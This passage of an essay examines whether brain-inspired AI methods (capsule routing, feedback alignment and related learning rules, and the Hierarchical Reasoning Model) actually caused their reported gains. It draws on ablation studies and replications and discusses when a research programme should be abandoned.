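3. Shrink the result to a length below 1, keeping its direction: $v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$.
4. Raise the score wherever a vote points the same way as the result: $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$.

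Suppose one lower capsule has found a loop and another a vertical stroke, and the possible wholes are a 9 and a 4. Both parts vote $(1,0)$ for the 9, so they agree about its pose. For the 4, the loop votes $(0,1)$ and the stroke votes $(0,-1)$. In the first round all coefficients are 0.5. Weighted by these coefficients, the votes for the 9 add up to $(1,0)$, which shrinks to length 0.5, and the votes for the 4 cancel out. The agreement raises both parts' scores for the 9 by 0.5, so their coefficients for it become 0.62. In the second round the 9's output vector has length 0.61, and the coefficients rise to 0.75. In the third round its length is 0.69.

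In this example, the 9 had already won in the first round, when every vote counted equally. The later rounds only increased the network's confidence in that answer. A small experiment can test whether routing does more than this in a real network.

### The claims of 2017 and 2018

The 2017 capsule network misclassified 0.25 per cent of the MNIST digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for a convolutional baseline with about four times as many weights. On images of two overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2 per cent for the capsule network and 8.1 per cent for the baseline. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which Sabour and colleagues compared to the first convolutional results on that dataset. They attributed the errors to the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in the image.

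"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested the effect of viewpoint on affNIST, a set of MNIST digits that have been slightly rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted. A capsule network and a convolutional network were trained on digits that were only shifted, and training stopped when both reached about 99.2 per cent accuracy on such digits. The capsule network then scored 79 per cent on affNIST, and the convolutional network scored 66 per cent.

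Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) changed the design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*. The pose became a four-by-four matrix, with a separate number for the object's presence, and routing became a search for tight clusters of votes. On smallNORB, a dataset of toys photographed from many angles, the network's error rate was 1.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for their convolutional baseline and 2.56 per cent for the best earlier result. They also trained both networks on a limited range of angles until each had an error rate of 3.7 per cent on those angles. On new angles, the error rate was 13.5 per cent for the capsule network and 20 per cent for the baseline.

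The third claim was that capsule networks resist adversarial images. Attacks that followed the network's own gradient did much less damage to the capsule network than to the baseline. Hinton and colleagues knew of Brendel and Bethge's work on saturated networks, so they counted the zeros in the gradient and found fewer than in the baseline. The gradient was smaller than the baseline's by two orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen in Brendel and Bethge's work. This rules out the crudest form of gradient masking. But when they made adversarial images on one convolutional network and tested them on a capsule network and a second convolutional network, the capsule network did not do noticeably better. An attacker could therefore avoid using the capsule network's gradient by training an ordinary network and making the images on that. This result was in the original paper and should have limited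 the robustness claim from the start.

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, tried to detect attacks instead of withstanding them. Capsule networks often include a second network that redraws the input from the winning capsule's vector. If an attacker makes the capsule network classify a 6 as a 1, the redrawn image tends to look like a 1 and differs from the input. They flagged any image that differed from its redrawn version by more than a threshold, which they set so that 5 per cent of genuine images would raise a false alarm.

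Frosst and colleagues gave two convolutional networks the same redrawing ability, with equal numbers of weights, and these also detected many attacks. Capsules were therefore not essential to the method, although they worked best. They also designed an attack against their own detector, which changed the image so that it would fool the classifier and still be redrawn well. It got past the detector on photographs of house numbers, but it changed the classification less often than an ordinary attack, particularly for capsules. Many of the successful images looked like the wrong digit. The method compares images pixel by pixel, and Frosst and colleagues expected this to fail on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where two similar pictures can have very different pixels.

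### Replacing the routing

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, swapped five routing methods, including those of 2017 and 2018, for uniform and random routing and changed nothing else. Uniform routing gave every link the same fixed strength, while random routing drew each strength between 0.8 and 1.2. A standard 34-layer convolutional network supplied the features, and they trained every version three times for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

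On CIFAR-10, the 2017 method with three rounds of routing scored 88.4 per cent, compared with 90.9 with uniform links and 91.1 with random links. The 2018 method scored 92.6, compared with 93.0 and 93.2. Only one of the five methods beat both uniform and random links, by 0.15 points, far less than the variation between runs. More rounds of routing usually lowered the score, and one method fell from 93 per cent with uniform links to 43 per cent with ten rounds.

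Routing did not help with unfamiliar positions either. Paik and colleagues trained on centred digits and tested on shifted ones, where the 2017 method scored 96.4 per cent with routing and 99.0 without. When they trained networks with routing and switched it off for the test, accuracy on smallNORB hardly changed. In most cases the capsule that was strongest before routing was still the strongest afterwards, as in the example of the 9.

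They traced part of the problem to the fourth step. A link that starts slightly stronger pulls the result towards its own vote, which strengthens the link again, and nothing stops the loop. After ten rounds most links were near zero and a few were near one, so the network could no longer represent uncertainty about where a part belonged. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) also ran the procedure for twenty rounds, and describes the resulting filtering of capsules more favourably, as a way to settle on the best pose.

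These results conflict with the inventors' own. Hinton and colleagues had reported an error rate on smallNORB of 9.7 per cent with one round of routing and 1.8 per cent with three. The first round weights all votes equally, so this comparison is nearly the same swap, and it strongly favours routing. In Paik and colleagues' tests, the 2017 and 2018 methods had error rates of 8 to 9.5 per cent on smallNORB with or without routing, worse than Hinton's convolutional baseline. Paik and colleagues acknowledged that the networks were overfitted (too closely adapted to the training images) and that they had not tried to fix this because they wanted only relative comparisons. But their tests never reproduced the 1.8 per cent error rate, so they cannot show that routing played no part in it. The tests needed a positive control, a network in which routing was known to help. The one-round comparison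 also has a weakness, because Hinton and colleagues may have chosen their other settings to suit three rounds.

Paik and colleagues concluded that capsules needed better routing. Researchers could draw the same conclusion after any number of routing methods had failed, so a kill rule would have to set a limit on how many may fail before the project ends.

### A better ordinary network

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021) lists five differences between the 2017 design and an ordinary convolutional network: the vote matrices, the routing, the squashing function, the loss and the reconstruction network. Gu, Tresp and Hu removed or replaced each in turn and averaged every score over five runs.

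Gu and colleagues also noticed that the 2017 baseline was weak. It had no global average pooling, a common final step that averages each filter's response over the whole image, so that it matters less where a feature appears. Its filters covered 5 by 5 pixels, while the capsule network's covered 9 by 9. They built an ordinary network with the capsule network's filters, followed by average pooling and one output layer. The table gives each network's accuracy on affNIST when all had reached about 99.2 per cent on ordinary digits.

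| Network | Weights | affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline of 2017 | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| The same, with shared vote matrices | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional, with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The capsule network's 13-point advantage became a 15-point deficit once the baseline included a standard component. Removing the routing helped the capsule network slightly, and sharing the vote matrices helped far more. Gu and colleagues explain that sharing the matrices makes the network in effect perform average pooling. Filter size also mattered. With 3-by-3 filters, the capsule network scored 61 per cent, below the old baseline's 65.

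On overlapping digits, by contrast, routing raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.3 per cent, and every other component helped too. Average pooling did badly because it merges the two digits' features. But an ordinary network with large filters and no pooling reached 97.1 per cent, against 95.2 for capsules. Gu and colleagues found no single ordinary network that won every comparison, so a defender can still argue that capsules are more versatile, though this is a much weaker claim than the original one.

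They did not test adversarial robustness, because the contest between attackers and defenders made it hard to draw a firm conclusion, but they report that Michels and colleagues fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones in a 2019 study. A later attack, the first designed for capsules, lowered the networks' accuracy further and got more images past the redrawing check.

### Looking for the hierarchy

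The tests so far measured accuracy, but Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, checked whether the network forms the tree of parts and wholes it is meant to form. They trained 121 versions of the 2017 design, with up to eight routing layers, on affNIST-style digits and CIFAR-10.

If routing builds a tree of parts and wholes for each image, a part should go to different wholes in different images. Researchers tested this by measuring how much each coupling coefficient varied between images and scaling the result to an effective number of destinations. A capsule that chose a single destination for each image, and used every destination equally often across images, would score the full number available. In a network with four routing layers, the second and third layers scored 1.7 and 1.8, so an active capsule's destination was nearly fixed regardless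 of the image. Only in the last layer, which is trained directly on the correct labels, did routing vary more among its destinations, the ten digits.

Capsule lengths also changed when the image was rotated or shifted, although only the direction should have changed. Every capsule in the first layer was active for every image, so none could indicate that a part was absent.

Many higher capsules were dead, including 63 per cent of those in the fourth layer, meaning that their length stayed near zero for all images. They never recovered because the update to a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights. When the output and the weights are both close to zero, neither can grow. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore fell with depth, from 79 per cent with two routing layers to 43 per cent with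 six.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also write that uniform routing gives better accuracy, but their results support this only for digits. On affNIST, uniform routing was more accurate in all 21 of the networks they list. On CIFAR-10, learned routing was more accurate in 19 of 21 and tied in the other two. A few of the uniform networks scored between 13 and 21 per cent, close to guessing, so their training probably failed. Learned routing may therefore help accuracy on photographs without building a hierarchy. This weakens the case against routing as a component but does not strengthen the safety argument, because an inspector who reads the coupling coefficients still learns almost nothing about the particular image.

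### Slow software and hardware

The available hardware and software may also have held capsules back. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, describe trying to run convolutional capsules on the graphics cards and similar chips used for nearly all machine learning. Capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but engineers had hand-tuned the software for graphics cards and similar chips to a small set of popular operations, and capsules needed others. Tools that generate code for new operations often produced code that ran far below full speed. The best workaround was to assemble capsules from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues more generally that an idea can win because it suits the available machines, and that a poor fit can make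 a better idea look like a failure.

Slow software is a good explanation of why few people trained large capsule networks, and it would make a kill rule based on training time unfair. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, made training 2.2 times faster with custom code, so the software caused at least some of the slowness.

Part of the computational burden comes from the 2017 design itself, which has a separate matrix for every pair of lower and higher capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that its routing layer needs 1.5 million weights for MNIST and 44 billion for ImageNet-sized pictures. They also find that, for large numbers of capsules of dimension $d$, routing takes roughly $d$ times as many operations as self-attention, which similarly determines how strongly vectors influence each other in transformers. Better software cannot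 remove that difference, though a different capsule design might.

Slow software also cannot directly explain the results of the swaps, because uniform and learned routing run on the same machine and a program's speed does not change its answer. Slowness could still affect the results indirectly if researchers had time to try fewer settings for the slower method. A kill experiment can address this by keeping the network small, giving both versions the same number of tuning trials, and recording speed separately from accuracy.

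Engineers are still working on the speed problem. *FastCaps* (2025) removes unneeded parts of a capsule network and simplifies its routing for programmable chips, and *CapsBeam* (2025) does the same for ultrasound imaging. *PR-CapsNet* (2025) applies routing to graphs, which are data about linked items. Recent papers also repeat the old claims. *CapsBeam* says capsules are more accurate than convolutional networks on MNIST, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026), which uses capsules as one component, credits them with better interpretability and generalisation. Evidently, negative tests published years after a famous result do not stop people from building on it.

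### Tests that were possible in 2017

None of the decisive experiments required a large network or a later discovery. The *Matrix Capsule With EM Routing Reproduce Report* (2017) shows that an outsider was already rebuilding the second design in December 2017. The compute estimates below are rough. One training run on images as small as MNIST digits probably took between a few hours and a day on a single graphics card.

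| Test | Claim at risk | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform routing on affNIST | Routing helps with new viewpoints | 10 runs |
| Baseline with average pooling on affNIST | Capsules handle new viewpoints better than ordinary networks | 5 runs, plus tuning |
| Baseline with large filters on overlapping digits | Capsules are better at separating objects | 5 longer runs, plus tuning |
| Attack aimed at the votes | Capsules resist adversarial images | Little training, but weeks of expert work |
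| Variation of coupling coefficients between images | Routing builds a hierarchy | 10 runs of a small network with several capsule layers |

Sabour and colleagues had already run part of the first test. Their results include networks with one round of routing, which amounts to uniform routing because all scores start at zero. On single digits, the error was 0.29 per cent with one round and 0.25 per cent with three, a difference of four images in ten thousand. Without the redrawing network, one round was slightly better. On overlapping digits, three rounds cut the error from 7.5 to 5.2 per cent. They reported no such comparison for affNIST, the dataset they used to test the viewpoint claim.

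The pooling baseline would have been the best experiment to run first. A team could have had the result within about a week, and it was so far from the claim that no reasonable threshold would have changed the conclusion. It would have been enough to reject the viewpoint claim for the 2017 design, but not for the 2018 design, because nobody in these studies both reproduced that design's results on photographed toys and explained them away.

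The hierarchy test matters most for safety and was the easiest to overlook. The 2017 network had only one routed step, from small fragments to whole digits, so it could not have contained a tree of several levels. Testing for one required building a deeper network and recording its coupling coefficients, which the program already computed. Sabour and colleagues argued for patience by comparing capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which needed many small insights before they overtook rival approaches. That is a fair response to a poor score on CIFAR-10, but a weaker one to coupling coefficients that barely change from one image to the next, because the hierarchy was supposed to be the reason to expect better scores later.

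## Learning rules modelled on the brain

Some researchers have copied how they think the brain learns, rather than its structure. They made no safety claims for their learning rules, which were meant to explain how a brain could learn or to train networks on new kinds of hardware. The case is useful because every brain-like rule tested in a careful 2018 study failed badly on a hard problem, and a reader could easily have concluded that the whole approach would never work. Within months, another group had trained networks on the same problem with a related rule and come close to the results of the standard method.

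### The weight transport problem

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a network's gradient. Suppose layer $l$ turns the activity of the layer below, $h_{l-1}$, into $h_l = \sigma(a_l)$, where $a_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The program runs the network forwards to the output layer $L$ and computes the error there, $\delta_L$. It then works backwards, deriving each layer's error from the layer above and using it to change the weights:

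$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \sigma'(a_l), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\,\delta_l\, h_{l-1}^{T}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. $W^T$ is the weight matrix with rows and columns swapped, which sends signals through the same connections in reverse.

Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. A computer can do this by reading the weights a second time, but a synapse, the connection between two neurons, carries signals in only one direction. In a brain, errors would have to return through other synapses with matching strengths, and *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) points out that synapses have no known pathway for sending their strengths to each other. This is called the weight transport problem. *The brain as a blueprint*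 (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, adds that backpropagation separates learning from ordinary operation in a way that brains probably do not.

### Feedback alignment and target propagation

Feedback alignment replaces $W_{l+1}^T$ with a fixed matrix of random numbers, $B_{l+1}$:

$$\delta_l = (B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

This can work even though the random matrices contain no information about the forward weights. Training gradually makes the forward weights roughly proportional to the transposes of the random matrices, so the feedback comes to point in a useful direction. A variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to every layer, replacing $B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}$ with $B_l\,\delta_L$.

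Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. If $f_l$ computes $h_l$ from $h_{l-1}$, a second set of weights, $g_l$, learns to recover $h_{l-1}$ from $h_l$. The network starts from the correct answer at the top and uses these approximate inverses to compute a target $\hat h_l$ for each layer below. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to reduce $\|h_l - \hat h_l\|^2$. Because the inverses are imperfect, difference target propagation adds a correction:

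$$\hat h_{l-1} = h_{l-1} + g_l(\hat h_l) - g_l(h_l)$$

If a layer has already reached its target, the two $g_l$ terms cancel and the layer below has nothing to change.

### The ImageNet test of 2018

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) compared these rules with backpropagation in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. One of the researchers, Timothy Lillicrap, had led the work that introduced feedback alignment, so the test was not hostile. The original version of difference target propagation used backpropagation to set one layer's target, so they also tested a simplified version without backpropagation.

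They searched by hand for network designs that suited difference target propagation, then tuned each rule separately with 60 random settings. Most of their networks were locally connected. As in a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, but every position has its own weights, because the brain has no known way to keep distant synapses equal. The table gives the percentage of test images that these networks misclassified. On ImageNet, random guessing would misclassify 99.9 per cent.

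| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.17 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.52 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| Simplified version | 1.98 | 46.63 | 99.28 |

The gap between feedback alignment and backpropagation was 0.1 points on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet. A kill rule that required a score within one point of backpropagation on MNIST would have passed all three alternatives, so MNIST clearly produces false passes here. Bartunov and colleagues explain that simple template matching works on handwritten digits because all 7s resemble a typical 7, but it fails on photographs of birds, which have no typical appearance. A learning rule that trains the lower layers poorly can therefore still do well on digits.

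Testing on an easy network can also hide the weakness. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below, feedback alignment misclassified 42.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and backpropagation misclassified 41.3 per cent. The gap was wider in locally connected networks, because the better design improved backpropagation by nine percentage points and feedback alignment by less than five.

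The ImageNet result had its own limits. Separate weights for every position take up a lot of memory, so Bartunov and colleagues had to shrink the network, and even backpropagation got 71 per cent of the images wrong. They tried 60 settings for each rule but trained only the best one beyond ten epochs, which favours settings that learn quickly at first. Direct feedback alignment did not fit in memory, so they never tested it on ImageNet. In the peer reviews that NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee noted that some error curves were still falling when training stopped, and another noted that new rules need careful retuning and perhaps larger networks. Bartunov and colleagues called it premature to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet. They claimed only that these rules did not solve the problem when applied without further adaptation.

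### Sign-symmetry, weight mirrors and direct feedback

In *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested sign-symmetry, a rule that the July study had left out. Under this rule, each feedback weight has the same sign as the corresponding forward weight but not the same size. They also used standard convolutional networks instead of locally connected ones. Changing both the rule and the network could have made the result hard to interpret, but they also ran plain feedback alignment in the new networks, and it still failed. The small network in the first test was therefore not the main reason feedback alignment had failed there.

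Akrout and colleagues let the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. Their weight mirror has a separate mode in which a layer's neurons fire at random. If the random activity $x$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the next layer receives $y = Wx$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[x y^T] = \sigma_x^2\, W^T$$

A feedback synapse that strengthens whenever the two neurons it connects are active together therefore drifts towards the required value without access to the forward weight. The second method adapts a 1994 idea by Kolen and Pollack. If a forward and a feedback weight receive identical changes and both decay by a fraction $\lambda$ at each step, the difference between them is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ each time, so they converge.

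Both groups trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images each got wrong.

| Learning rule | Xiao and colleagues | Akrout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Feedback alignment | 90.5 | 97.4 |
| Sign-symmetry | 37.9 | 39.2 |
| Weight mirror | not tested | 30.2 |
| Kolen-Pollack | not tested | 29.2 |

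In the larger ResNet-50, the weight mirror had an error of 23.4 per cent, compared with 23.9 for Kolen-Pollack and 22.9 for backpropagation. In AlexNet, an older design, sign-symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation, with an error of 47.6 per cent against 49.2.

Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) argued in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* that results in computer vision alone cannot show whether a training method works. They tested direct feedback alignment on eight tasks in four other fields. It matched backpropagation in two of three systems for predicting which advertisements people would click. In classifying scientific papers by their citations, it came within a few points of backpropagation for most designs.

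Direct feedback alignment did much worse on language. Launay and colleagues trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Backpropagation reached 29.8. Direct feedback alignment reached 52.0 when each block of layers could still use backpropagation internally, and 93.3 when feedback went to almost every layer separately. They expected more tuning to help and had some reason to, since changes to the optimiser had already lowered the first of these scores from 95.0 to 52.0. But perplexity rose as they removed more of the weight transport, which the rule is meant to eliminate.

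### Ending an instance and ending a family

An instance is one rule in one setting, and a family is every rule built on the same principle, in this case that a network can learn without copying its forward weights into the feedback path. The 2018 test ruled out four instances, plain feedback alignment and three versions of difference target propagation, as ready-made replacements for backpropagation on ImageNet in one small locally connected network. It did not include sign-symmetry, tasks other than images, or feedback weights that learn to match the forward ones (in target propagation, they learn to invert each layer), so it could not rule out the family.

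The evidence against plain feedback alignment has since become stronger. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026), the method scored 0.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with AlexNet, the same as guessing. Rescaling the activity within the network raised this to 11.3 per cent, and a newer optimiser raised it to 20.2 per cent. The evidence on target propagation is less certain because none of the three replies retested it.

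Abandoning a whole family of learning rules requires a reason for the failure that applies to every member. Akrout and colleagues measured the angle between each rule's feedback and the feedback that backpropagation would have given. An angle of 90 degrees means that the two are unrelated. For feedback alignment, the angle stayed above 80 degrees in most layers, while for the weight mirror it stayed below 25. The problem was therefore that fixed random feedback carried too little information, and rules with better feedback could avoid it. This measurement would also make a good early test, since it shows which layers receive a useless signal before a full training run.

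The methods in these replies still raise doubts about biological plausibility, however. Sign-symmetry still needs the signs of the forward weights. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) objects that Kolen-Pollack learning needs exactly matching changes in two separate places, which it calls "as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry". Akrout and colleagues had already partly answered this objection with a circuit in which each synapse computes its own change from ordinary signals, but the two sets of changes must still match. According to *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026), both methods also need an extra process outside normal operation, which limits their plausibility.

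If the purpose is to explain the brain, researchers could pass a kill rule based only on accuracy by gradually restoring the operations they had promised to remove. The plan should therefore also list the operations that the learning rule may not use. A scope statement for the 2018 test could have read: "If fixed random feedback stays more than ten points behind backpropagation on ImageNet after equal tuning, we will stop work on fixed random feedback. We may still work on learned feedback, provided that no synapse uses another synapse's weight."

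### Brain-like learning in 2025 and 2026

Backpropagation is still the standard way to train networks, but some alternatives now come close on ImageNet. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of brain-like computation, reports that ResNet-18 reached 69.3 per cent accuracy when trained with the best version of product feedback alignment, against 69.7 with backpropagation. It also finds that the best large-scale results come from rules that closely approximate the gradient rather than strictly local ones, in which a synapse uses only signals from its neighbours.

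Direct feedback alignment still falls further behind backpropagation in deeper networks. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, replaced the rule's fixed random matrices with small trained networks. In a four-layer network, their version scored 78.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 81.4 for backpropagation and 71.6 for the original rule. In a 32-layer network with feedback at the finest level, their version scored 81.5, against 92.2 for backpropagation and 60.6 for the original rule.

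Predictive coding is another member of the family. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network tries to reduce the total prediction error:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|z_l - f_l(z_{l-1})\|^2$$

During training, the program fixes the input $z_0$ and the correct answer $z_L$. It first adjusts the activities in between to lower $E$, and then adjusts the weights. Each adjustment uses only the errors of neighbouring layers. This makes the rule local, but it also means that the signal from the correct answer is multiplied by roughly the step size $\lambda$ at every layer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a layer ten steps from the output first receives about a ten-billionth of the original error.

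*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) rescaled the network so that its activity stayed stable at any depth, and trained networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The networks' scores were competitive, but *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) argues that their middle layers hardly learned. Skip connections carried a copy of the signal past each layer, so the input could reach the last layers almost unchanged. When Mohammadi and Ororbia traced the error through a 64-layer network, they found that it took thousands of steps to reach the early layers.

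They then removed the skip connections, so that the signal had to pass through every layer. Standard predictive coding scored 97.8 per cent on MNIST with four layers but 13.4 per cent, close to guessing, with 32. With 128 layers, their own method, which sends the output error directly to the hidden layers, scored 95.8 per cent and backpropagation scored 95.0. But the four-layer network beat all the 128-layer ones, so MNIST does not need the depth that both groups were trying to make useful. Freezing the middle layers at their random starting values and seeing whether accuracy falls could test the earlier claim directly.

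Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, moved to the harder dataset. They nudged the output slightly towards the correct answer, then slightly away, and compared the two resulting states, instead of fixing the output to the answer. Nudging and fixing worked about equally well on CIFAR-100, but nudging was clearly better on a shrunken version of ImageNet, so testing only on the easier benchmark would again have missed an important difference. Their ten-layer network got 33.8 per cent of full-size ImageNet images wrong, compared with 32.4 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. The comparison looks fair, because they tuned the settings that the two methods share before those specific to their own. Comparing two states is harder to justify as neuroscience, but a version that needs only one state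 had an error of 34.7 per cent.

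## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient Intelligence released a small network that solved puzzles on which much larger language models failed completely. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed its performance to a feature borrowed from the brain, where slow regions guide fast ones. They wanted better reasoning and made no claims about safety. The scores largely held up when outsiders checked them, so the dispute that followed was about what caused the high scores.

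### Two modules and an outer loop

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights, divided between two modules of the same design, each a four-layer transformer. Each module keeps a state, a large set of numbers that it updates repeatedly. The fast module updates its state $z_L$ at every step, using the slow state $z_H$ and the puzzle $\tilde{x}$. The slow module updates once every $T$ steps:

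$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, \tilde{x}) \;\;\text{(every step)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \;\;\text{(every } T \text{ steps)}$$

In practice, the slow module updates twice in one pass through the network, each time after two updates of the fast module. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as an abstract planner that directs the fast module's detailed work.

An outer loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times. After each pass, the program reads an answer from the slow state, and both states carry over into the next pass. In training, the program also scores the answer and adjusts the weights after every pass. A small extra output learns to estimate whether to stop or continue. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the released code uses this halting signal only in training and almost always runs every pass at test time.

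HRM's best-known result came from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each task gives two or three example pairs, which show a grid before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. HRM receives one grid at a time with a puzzle identifier, never the examples and the new grid together, so it has to learn which rule goes with which identifier. It must therefore train on the example pairs from the test tasks, though not on the test answers. The program makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time the network solves the copies, and the program reverses the alterations and submits the two most common answers as its two permitted attempts.

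Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3 per cent, compared with 21.0 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. They also compared HRM with the cortex of mice, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of a state along its $i$-th main direction, so a state that varies equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. The two states of an untrained network had nearly equal ratios, so the difference came from training. In mice, higher areas of the cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was correlational and did not show that the hierarchy caused the good scores.

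### ARC Prize's component swap

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, examined the model in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32 per cent on 100 hidden tasks, compared with the 41 per cent it quotes for the public ones. The run, including training, took about nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize accepted the result as genuine because nobody had matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty and it expected an overfitted model to fall to about 10 per cent or less.

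ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer of equal size and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures from the same analysis, and the table uses them for everything except the transformer's score without the loop. That score is approximate because ARC Prize says only that the two designs performed about equally without the loop.

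| | One pass | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| Slow and fast modules | 19% | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues compared a model that had both the hierarchy and the adaptive loop with a baseline that had neither, so they could not tell which of the two had helped. Results from models with only one of these components show that the loop accounts for most of the 20-point difference. The hierarchy adds almost nothing without the loop and about three points with it.

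ARC Prize's replacement network had as many weights as HRM but used less computation, which may explain part of HRM's lead. Both this mismatch and the lack of tuning favour HRM, so a fairer comparison would more likely shrink the lead than widen it. In a similar test on Sudoku, Ge and colleagues removed HRM's slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers. The resulting network was as accurate as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

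These results count against the two timescales, but not against every idea taken from neuroscience. The loop might still support the brain as a useful source of ideas, since Wang and colleagues also related it to feedback connections in the brain, but it is much older than HRM. ARC Prize compares it to the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that applies the same layers repeatedly and learns when to stop.

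### Refinement, transfer and puzzle identifiers

ARC Prize also varied the number of passes through the loop. Using two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. On these puzzles, the loop helps mainly by improving training, rather than by letting the network check and correct its answer at test time. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points more than a network trained with a single pass. On Sudoku, Wang and colleagues found that extra passes at test time helped much more.

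The original training set had 960 tasks, of which 400 were the evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained on those 400 alone, HRM still scored 31 per cent, so most of its ability came from the example pairs of the tasks it would face. Some transfer between those 400 tasks was still possible. Training a separate network for each task would rule that out, but ARC Prize did not have time to run this test. It guessed that the score would fall to about 21 per cent, the result of an earlier method that learns each task from scratch. *How to Train Your HRM* later compared ways of dividing the training and found that training on all tasks together worked best. It recommends spending at least twice as much test-time computation on this shared training as on specialising a network for each task. This suggests that transfer helps, but it does not show what HRM would score without it.

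Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the identifiers in a simplified successor to HRM. The model scored 40 per cent with the correct identifiers and zero with blank or random ones, although the grids and weights were the same. They suggest that each identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored rule. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle contributed 10.75 points, and the network already scored 38.25 per cent after its first recursion step, compared with 40.5 after its fourth. A reader who saw only the final score could easily have attributed all of it to deep reasoning.

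### The Tiny Recursive Model

HRM's successor, Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, has a single two-layer network and at most 7 million weights on ARC-AGI. It scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with HRM's 40.3, and 85.3 per cent on a set of hard mazes, compared with HRM's 74.5.

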